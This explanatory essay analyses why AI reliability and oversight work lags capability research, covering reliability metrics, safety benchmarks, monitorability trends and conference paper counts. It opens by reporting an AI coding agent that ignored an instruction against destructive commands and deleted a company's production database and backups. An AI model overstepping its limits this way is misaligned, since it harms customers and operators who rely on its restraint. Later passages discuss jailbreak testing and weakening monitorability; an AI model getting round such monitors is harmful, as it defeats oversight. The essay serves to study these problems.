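# Why AI reliability and oversight work gets less attention than capability gains

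## What reliability and oversight engineering is, and what it would mean to neglect it

Work on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capability research makes systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or prove harder theorems. Reliability and oversight engineering builds the tests, monitors, audits, checkers and procedures that make those systems dependable and open to correction. People in the field often complain that it gets too few papers, too little money and too few people. This complaint combines several claims, some of which are much easier to support than others.

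### A capable agent that deleted a database

In April 2026 PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, was using an AI coding agent. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands, with little step-by-step direction. This agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model was very good by the usual measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, ranked it second of 155 when it came out that February. The model also scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can resolve 500 real issues from open-source software projects.

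During a routine task, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on, and all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

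When PocketOS demanded a reason, the agent answered "I guessed instead of verifying", as eWeek reported in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. A model's later explanation of its conduct is weak evidence of what caused it. The permissions and safeguards involved are easier to establish. PocketOS had created the access token for routine work and, according to eWeek, did not realize that it also gave access to production. No human had to confirm the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, reproduces the single command that deleted it. Customers who deleted a storage volume by hand in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through the interface that programs use took effect immediately. Railway recovered the critical files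 and extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through that interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

That repair, a delay on deletions, didn't require a more capable model. It works whichever model sends the command, and it protects against a tired human's mistakes just as well. One incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it illustrates a limitation of the 79% figure. Because that figure is the share of tasks completed, a harmless failure and a ruinous one lower it by the same amount.

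### The terms

Capability, then, is what an AI system can do at its best or on average, usually scored as the share of tasks completed. Reliability is how dependably it performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their account of it from aviation, nuclear power and car making, and split it into four parts (with twelve metrics underneath):

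- consistency: the same result on repeated runs
- robustness: steady performance when the wording of a request or the surrounding software changes a little
- predictability: confidence that matches actual success, so that users know when to check
- safety, in the narrow sense that failures do limited damage

*New Paper*, a plain-language companion piece by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes accuracy, which concerns how often a system fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of its failures. On this view, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very dependable within its limits.

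Oversight is the means by which people, or tools acting for them, see what an AI system does, judge it and correct it. Verification is the narrower job of checking that a particular output or system meets its requirements. Most of the tools are familiar from outside AI:

- A regression test reruns a fixed set of old cases after every change, to catch anything that has stopped working. A payroll office puts last month's payslips through its updated software; a shop tries two hundred past refund requests on its chatbot before switching to a new model.
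- A monitor watches a system while it runs and raises an alarm or stops it. Banks run one on card payments to spot fraud. Another might read each command an agent is about to send and hold back the deletions.
- An audit log records who did what and when. The version history of a shared document is one, and so is a hospital's list of the staff who opened a patient's file.
- A proof checker confirms mechanically that every step of a formal argument follows from the rules. Mathematicians use one called Lean. The type checker in many programming languages, which rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date, is a humbler relative.

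Keeping old versions of files can matter as much as catching the error. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude said he had lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber some pages. The files were recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

A check can fail to help because it runs too late or never runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this with coverage, the number of required checks that ran before their deadlines divided by the number of checks the task required. A confirmation step for a deletion has its deadline just before the command goes out. At PocketOS that step never ran, and an alarm ten seconds later would not have counted.

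Oversight can also fail because the checks themselves are poor, which coverage does not measure. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. METR does not treat the result as a limit on capability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the models all date from 2024 and 2025. The result is more direct evidence about verification, because the tests checked whether the code worked on certain cases,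 while the maintainers also cared about code quality and about breakages elsewhere.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents face the same hundred tasks. Agent A succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 per run, independently of its other runs. Agent B always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other ten. Both average 90% in a single run. If each task is run eight times, however, A is expected to succeed all eight times on only about 43 tasks, while B does so on 90.

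| Expected share of tasks solved | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In a single run | 90% | 90% |
| In at least one of eight runs | 99.999999% | 90% |
| In all eight runs | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. In general, if an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the second formula to agents in business workflows. Researchers call the at-least-once measure pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the every-time measure, pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers.

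Agent A is better if something can recognize a correct answer and failed attempts do no harm, because the operator can run it eight times and keep an answer that passes. Yao and colleagues give code with unit tests as the natural setting for pass@k. An airline cannot rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best result, so B is much easier to manage there, because the operator can learn which ten tasks to hand to a person. Good verification can therefore partly substitute for consistency. This is also why Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a human reviews its work, yet unacceptable as an autonomous system.

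Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. The second figure would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of solving each task on every run, independent of the other runs, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks. The gap between single-run and repeated success persists in newer models, though unevenly. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one group at least once in three attempts, and 15 all three times. In another group it failed all 18 tasks on every attempt, so its gap there was zero. GPT-6 Astra's gap was also zero in one group of tasks. A small gap is a good sign only if the model also has a decent success rate.

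Measuring any of this takes more runs than measuring a single score. If a task has n runs and c successes, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed, nine of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 20%. Agent A's average over many tasks would still approach 43%, because some tasks would have ten successes out of ten and count as 100%.

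*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that if an agent succeeds in every observed run of a task, its true probability of success isn't necessarily one, and if it fails every run, that probability isn't necessarily zero. On 43% of tasks, A succeeds in all eight runs, which looks exactly like B at its best. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the estimate also assumes earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Testers can meet this assumption by resetting a simulated shop between runs, but PocketOS had no way to reset its database.

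### Small, shrinking or too small

People who say that reliability and oversight are neglected may mean that the work gets a small share of attention, that its share is falling, or that its share is too small. These are separate claims. If a field grows from 100 of 10,000 papers to 300 of 60,000, it has tripled in size while its share has halved. A small share also isn't necessarily a shortage. Inspecting a bridge costs far less than building one, but that alone doesn't show that there are too few inspectors. Work is undersupplied when more of it would be worth the cost to everyone affected, so showing that it is undersupplied requires a standard of comparison as well as a count.

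The full argument for undersupply rests on four premises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Reliability and oversight are distinct from capability. The test is to measure both on the same models over time. If dependability and ease of checking rose in step with task scores, much of the separate work would be unnecessary.
2. They get less attention than capability. Here the evidence is whatever one can count: papers, citations, announcements, money, computing power, staff.
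3. Incentives cause the gap. A gap alone cannot establish this, because the work might be scarce for other reasons, such as difficulty or a lack of trained people. Better evidence comes from cases where the rewards changed, through a new grant or a legal duty, say, and the amount of work did or did not follow.
4. The result falls short of what would be worth having. This needs an estimate of the harm that more testing or monitoring would prevent, set against its price. The harm includes externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than those who decide. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and records in the outage, and they had not chosen how the company set up its agent.

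One premise can be false while the others are true. For example, the work could be distinct, scarce and worth expanding, but scarce mainly because few people know how to do it. Better rewards alone would then do little to relieve the shortage until more people had the training.

### Why counts disagree

Reliability and oversight research is hard to count because much of it serves several purposes at once. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps people oversee the model and can also help engineers improve it. Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behavior, makes a chatbot more useful and steers it toward what its developers intend. A single paper may cover both reducing hallucinations (fluent false statements), which raises average accuracy and so counts as capability, and teaching a model to signal when it is unsure, which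 improves predictability and so counts as reliability.

Most published counts use the label "safety research", which overlaps with reliability and oversight engineering but doesn't match it. Definitions of the label vary even within one institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects, and excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers only technical research on unintended behavior, and within that only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a model learns what its objective should be). Neither definition mentions hallucinations by name, so the entries for hallucinations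 below apply each definition's general rules.

| Kind of work | ETO | Toner and Acharya |
|---|---|---|
| Defense against inputs designed to cause errors | In | In |
| Interpretability | In | In, but without a borderline group of papers on language models |
| Training on human feedback | In as reward specification or alignment; less likely if the paper stresses benchmark gains | In as reward learning, unless its citations place it with ordinary reinforcement learning |
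| Reducing hallucinations | In if the aim is dependable use; out if the aim is general accuracy | No category of its own; might enter under robustness |
| Monitoring and control | In | No category of its own |
| Training for users | In | Out |

Differences in method also affect the results. ETO trained a classifier on articles its staff had labeled by hand, then applied it to English-language AI papers. Toner and Acharya searched for keywords in groups of papers linked by citation and discarded any group in which less than 40% of a sample looked relevant. Their results therefore include irrelevant papers from the groups they kept and miss relevant papers outside those groups. They also did not search for "distributional shift", in which a system meets conditions unlike its training data, because the phrase is common throughout machine learning, whereas ETO lists that topic as safety research.

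Comparing years under one fixed definition avoids part of the problem, though authors may relabel similar work as "safety" when the word becomes fashionable. The classifier can also distort the count. ETO used the year of publication as one of the clues for producing its training labels, which could build part of a trend into the results, and ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Neither method is likely to count a change like Railway's 48-hour undo, which was released as a product update and described in a company blog post.

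## Whether more capable systems become reliable and checkable by themselves

A sufficiently capable system might need no separate reliability work. An agent that completed every task correctly would give the same result on every run and could correctly report complete confidence each time. If real systems were approaching that point, the small share of attention given to reliability would not be a concern.

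Rabanser and colleagues accept that this argument holds for a perfectly accurate agent but think it has little practical force. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. An agent that handles 99% of 10,000 customer requests correctly still fails a hundred times, and its operator would want to know which requests failed and how badly. It therefore matters how much dependability rises with task scores while agents are still imperfect.

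### Twelve metrics for four dimensions

To find out, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, but kept only 26 of the 50 because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

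Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To vary the conditions, the team then had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data the agent received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used another language model to look for rule violations, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

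| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same success or failure on every run |
| | Action types | Same mix of actions on every run |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions on every run |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time on every run |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change |
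| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the broken rules were |

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the task's runs that succeed, and averages these scores over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and an even split would score 0. Over many runs, an agent that averages 90%, like both agents in the earlier example, would score 0.64 if its failures fall at random and 1 if it always fails the same tasks.

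Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The metric is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that fails after reporting 90% confidence loses 0.81 on that task, while one that reported 30% loses 0.09.

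Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still look good. To calculate safety, they multiply the frequency of rule-breaking by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. This score can be high even when the breaches are fairly serious. In the Princeton team's online profile *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of cases, with an average severity of about 0.63, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The product is about 0.03, so the safety score is 0.97.

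### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same project, lists 15 agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. More accurate agents tend to be more reliable, but across these agents, ten more percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability. In their lay summary, Rabanser and colleagues describe models that have become far more capable over two years but "only slightly more reliable".

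The dashboard also covers four models that came out after the first version of the paper: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy improved noticeably for all four. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models have since come out, so the pattern may have changed.

Accuracy still rose faster than reliability after the team made two corrections. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs were not unanimous, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five on a task got the same consistency score as one that succeeded half the time. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the team fixed the formula. The team also found that agents working on GAIA could reach the answers, either in a file in their working directory or in copies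 of the benchmark online, and closed these leaks.

How much more slowly reliability improves than accuracy depends partly on the scale. The weakest agent in the table completes 16.7% of tasks and still scores 0.69 for reliability. It scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks, and 0.92 for robustness, because it keeps most of the little accuracy it has. Reliability therefore starts high and has less room to rise. The best agents have closed 76% of the distance between the weakest agent's accuracy and 100%, and 58% of the distance between its reliability and a perfect score. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but saying it has improved "only slightly" seems too strong.

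However, some of the gain in reliability reflects higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent becomes more "predictable" just by solving more tasks. Predictability accounts for more than three quarters of the difference between the least and most reliable agents in the table, rising from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. The metrics are therefore less independent of capability than Rabanser and colleagues intended. Robustness, the dimension least tied to accuracy, improved least, though it was already close to its maximum.

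Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have warned of well-known failures, such as an unauthorized purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, which compliance testing might have caught. However, they matched the metrics to the failures after the fact. A stronger test would score agents before release and check whether those with low scores cause more incidents.

### Tasks that almost anyone can do

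Agents fail often on GAIA and τ-bench, so some inconsistency there is unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four closely related variants. The root prompt of each family had to be simple to explain, easy without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

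The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from multiplying the chance of a correct answer across four answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets all four right 89% of the time. At 99.5% accuracy, it would get all four right 98% of the time. On tasks like these, further gains in ordinary accuracy would close most of the gap without any separate work on consistency.

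Differences between models support the same reading. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families solved at least once hardly varied, from 98.5% to 100%, while the share solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. So the benchmark that Kelly and colleagues built to expose unreliability also provides some of the best evidence that better models are more dependable, at least on easy work. Comparing only the at-least-once scores would miss this improvement.

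Improvement looks least automatic in vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. These percentages don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately started from prompts that some model had already answered incorrectly.

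### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) approached the question from the side of safety research in *Safetywashing*. The title, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. If a model's score on a safety benchmark can be predicted from its general ability, then a higher score may show only that the model is more capable. They tested this in four steps:

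1. Collect the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, covering skills such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Put them in a matrix X with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores spread more widely.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights w, with squares adding up to 1, for which the weighted totals Xw vary most from model to model. Each model's total is its capability score.
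4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, turned if necessary so that higher means safer. Then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The third step works because models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the rest, so one weighted total accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the scores. In the fourth step, the rank correlation without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

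Several benchmarks that researchers had treated as measures of safety correlated strongly with capability. They included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, and MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a chatbot's answers. Correlations were weak or negative for measures of social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules). WMDP tests for knowledge useful for making weapons and counts less of it as safer. The correlation there was strongly negative because more capable models have more of this knowledge.

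The relation between calibration and capability depended on the metric. The Brier score improved with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone was only weakly related to it. This fits the arithmetic above, since the Brier score reflects both how often an agent is right and how well its confidence predicts when it is right. A developer could therefore report real progress on "calibration" without improving the match between confidence and success.

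These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the leading models have changed a great deal since. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines whether one capability score is enough by comparing how well a single index and several factors predict models' scores on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For benchmarks of economic usefulness, its tests of structure and its tests of prediction give conflicting results. If capability has several dimensions, a safety benchmark with a weak correlation in the fourth step may still measure a kind of capability that the first principal component misses.

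### Scale or safety training

A correlation between capability and reliability does not show that greater capability made models more reliable. Newer models are usually more capable, but they have also had more training aimed at following rules, refusing dangerous requests and admitting uncertainty. If developers had scaled up models without that training, calibration and compliance might not have improved.

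Calibration and safety have improved noticeably in recent models, while outcome consistency and discrimination have improved little. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers optimized for the first two and have not yet tried to optimize for the others, or have found it harder. They cannot confirm this because companies do not publish how they train their leading models.

Jailbreak tests provide some evidence beyond the agent benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tries to break the safeguards of leading models before and after release. Between model generations, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, every system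 tested remained vulnerable, and protection varied across companies. If scale were the reason safeguards improved, companies with similarly capable models should have similarly strong protection. The variation looks more like a difference in effort, though companies may also differ in how much misuse they will tolerate.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family helps separate the two explanations, since a developer probably trains them in similar ways. Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size within families, which suggests that scale contributes to the improvement. However, smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more from run to run. That variation would be useful in a brainstorming tool but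 would make it harder for an auditor to approve a procedure.

Ren and colleagues could reply that their main conclusion holds whatever made the scores rise. A benchmark that can't be used to distinguish a safer model from a merely more capable one is a poor way to show safety progress. They also separately analyzed base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, so assistant training cannot explain a correlation among them.

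The cause matters, however, for judging whether this work is neglected. If scale improves compliance, a company could cut back its separate work on compliance and lose little. But cutting back would be a mistake if the improvement comes from targeted training, because the same figures would then show what that separate work has achieved. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by training models of several sizes with the same recipe, with and without the safety training. Only a few companies could afford to do that at the scale of the leading models.

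### Whether people can see what the system is doing

A system can be dependable but hard to check, so evidence that it is dependable doesn't show that people can oversee it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice, the monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's commands, the reasoning it writes before acting, or both.

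AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight might change as systems became more capable. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduced the report, says the report drew on 25 expert interviews and covered auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterward. The report warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. AISI then used its pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make monitoring work. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

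This is strong evidence against the idea that systems become easier to check as they become more capable, since the institute made its prediction first and has access to models that outside researchers don't. It is less conclusive about the cause, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers trends across successive models, which differ in training and design as well as in ability. The agent benchmarks have the same problem. The weakening properties also leave monitors with less to work with, but that doesn't mean monitors have already stopped catching bad behavior.

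More capable models can also help with oversight. They may make better monitors, and in mathematics they can write proofs that software can check. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that govern fluids. Readers can check such a proof without trusting the model or following its reasoning. But people had to build the proof checkers first, and nothing comparable exists for most of what agents do. For example, no checker can establish from first principles that a company wanted its old bookings deleted.

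### Which properties follow accuracy

Ren and colleagues' fourth step also works on the figures in Princeton's tracker, with accuracy in place of their capability score. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy and by each of the twelve metrics gives these correlations:

| Metric | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Compliance | 0.84 |
| Environment robustness | 0.63 |
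| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
| Resource consistency | 0.46 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.19 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.15 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.07 |
| Fault robustness | −0.08 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and models from the same developer are not independent cases. The ordering at the top and bottom is still informative.

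Calibration and compliance improve with capability. Calibration scores, like Brier scores, have a built-in link to accuracy, but accuracy doesn't fully explain them. The most reliable agent is 75% accurate and scores 0.93 for calibration, well above the 0.75 it would get by always claiming certainty. Consistency on elementary tasks also improves with capability, based on Kelly and colleagues' evidence. It is reasonable to argue that capability research will deliver all three, unless targeted training turns out to have produced the gains.

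Several other properties show no dependable improvement. More accurate agents are hardly better at coping with reworded requests, and they are no more likely to take the same route to an answer. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80%, ties for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, where 0.5 is what random guessing would give. An operator who wanted to send that agent's doubtful cases to a person would learn almost nothing from its stated confidence. Monitorability has gone backward. (Fault robustness is a special case, because eight of the 15 agents already score 1.00 and have no room to improve.)

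It is unclear whether more capable agents produce more consistent outcomes. Consistency correlates moderately with accuracy across the table, but smaller models often match or beat larger ones in the same family, and an agent that fails every time also scores well on consistency. More capable agents break rules less often, but it is unclear whether their remaining violations are less severe. Severity matters because a single violation, such as deleting a database, can outweigh a long record of compliance.

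## What conferences accept and what researchers cite

Several kinds of dependability don't improve just because systems become more capable, so someone has to work on them separately. Published papers are the easiest part of that work to count. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, above all at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Papers at these conferences help researchers get jobs and grants, so the conference programs are a reasonable guide to what the field rewards.

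### Safety's share of accepted papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 through 2026, apart from NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The AI safety class focuses on the most advanced systems and on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

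| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose about 25-fold while the conferences grew more than fourfold, so on these figures safety is not losing ground to capability there.

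Most of the growth came from outside the organizations known for this work. The project searched the safety papers for mentions of safety organizations, research programs and funders, including leading AI companies. For 2026, it found a connection in only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text it could retrieve. It estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion. Many researchers with no special tie to AI safety now seem to think the subject is worth working on.

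Part of the 25-fold rise probably reflects the definition, because few papers in 2019 could have been about the misalignment of advanced general-purpose models when such models barely existed. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much broader definition and reports that safety research grew 312%, or roughly fourfold, between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. The two counts cover different papers, so they needn't agree, but the broader definition probably gives a better idea of how fast work on dependability in general has grown.

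The definition also creates a problem for the second premise, that reliability and oversight get less attention than capability. A paper on calibration would probably go into the second class, which covers truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, and so fall outside the 8.3%. The project's summary gives a total only for the safety class. The other 53,466 papers include work on reliability, fairness and general capabilities, so the share of research on reliability and oversight could be higher than 8.3%.

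Nor does all of the 8.3% belong to it. The largest subdomains are about understanding and training models, while those closest to day-to-day oversight are small:

| Subdomain | Typical aim | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstand inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
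| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests or outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work that is hard for them to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch a system while it runs | 53 |
| Control | Limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do | 9 |

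Scalable oversight, monitoring and control together account for 226 papers, or 0.4% of those the conferences accepted. Adding red-teaming, safeguards, adversarial robustness and dangerous-capability evaluations brings the total to 1,064 papers, or 1.9%, and including interpretability raises the share to 3.1%. These percentages cover all eight years, so they understate the present level. Even so, only about one in every thousand accepted papers was on monitoring.

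The classification has other weaknesses. The boundary between safety and reliability is fuzzy, and the model reads only titles and abstracts, so its labels depend heavily on how authors describe their work. The project also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears, so researchers may have written more control papers than the nine it found at three conferences.

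### Few submissions or many rejections

A subject can be rare at a conference because few people submit papers on it or because reviewers reject most of the papers they receive. If reviewers undervalue the work, conferences could change how they judge it. A shortage of submissions would instead point to researchers' earlier choices about what to study.

Accepted papers alone can't separate the two. Suppose a subject makes up a fraction q of submissions, and reviewers accept it at rate a and everything else at rate b. Its share s of the accepted papers then satisfies

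s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) × a/b.

A large q with a low a can produce the same s as a small q with a high a. Telling these cases apart requires a breakdown by subject of the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances for the main track, an overall acceptance rate of 24.5%, but does not break these totals down by subject. *PaperScorer* (2026) notes that NeurIPS and ICML publish only accepted papers on OpenReview, the website that handles their reviews, whereas ICLR also publishes rejected ones.

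The most useful study of the question, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), draws on that record. It examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 and sorted them into topics by their content. Xu, Dai and colleagues also tried to repeat the study for NeurIPS 2024, where authors can choose to make their reviews public, but the sample was too lopsided to use, with 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones.

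ICLR accepted 30.4% of papers overall. Among the 146 topics with enough papers to compare, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

This range puts rough limits on how much reviewing could change safety's share. An 8.3% share of acceptances would correspond to about 13% of submissions if safety papers were accepted at the rate of the least successful topic, and about 6% at the rate of the most successful. Even at the lowest rate, the nine safety papers accepted in 2019 imply that safety made up less than 0.6% of submissions that year. Reviewing may make safety's share somewhat smaller or larger, but most of the gap between monitoring's 53 papers and interpretability's 657 probably arises before submission.

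The calculation assumes that the other conferences behave like ICLR and that small topics fare no worse than the 146 larger ones. It also doesn't measure discouragement, since a researcher who expects reviewers to dismiss a better regression test as mere engineering may never write the paper.

### Whether reviewers mark this work down

At ICLR, reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 10, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, makes a recommendation in the light of the reviews. To find out whether topic matters beyond the ratings, Xu and colleagues compared two statistical models of acceptance. The first used only a paper's average score and its year:

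log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β × score + γ × year,

where P is the probability of acceptance. The second added a separate term for each topic. Extra terms always improve the fit a little by chance, so the test is whether they improve it by more than chance would. They did, though not by a great deal. In the stricter version, which counted each paper once and let the effect of scores vary from year to year, the test statistic was 180.4, where chance alone would give 146 on average (p = 0.028).

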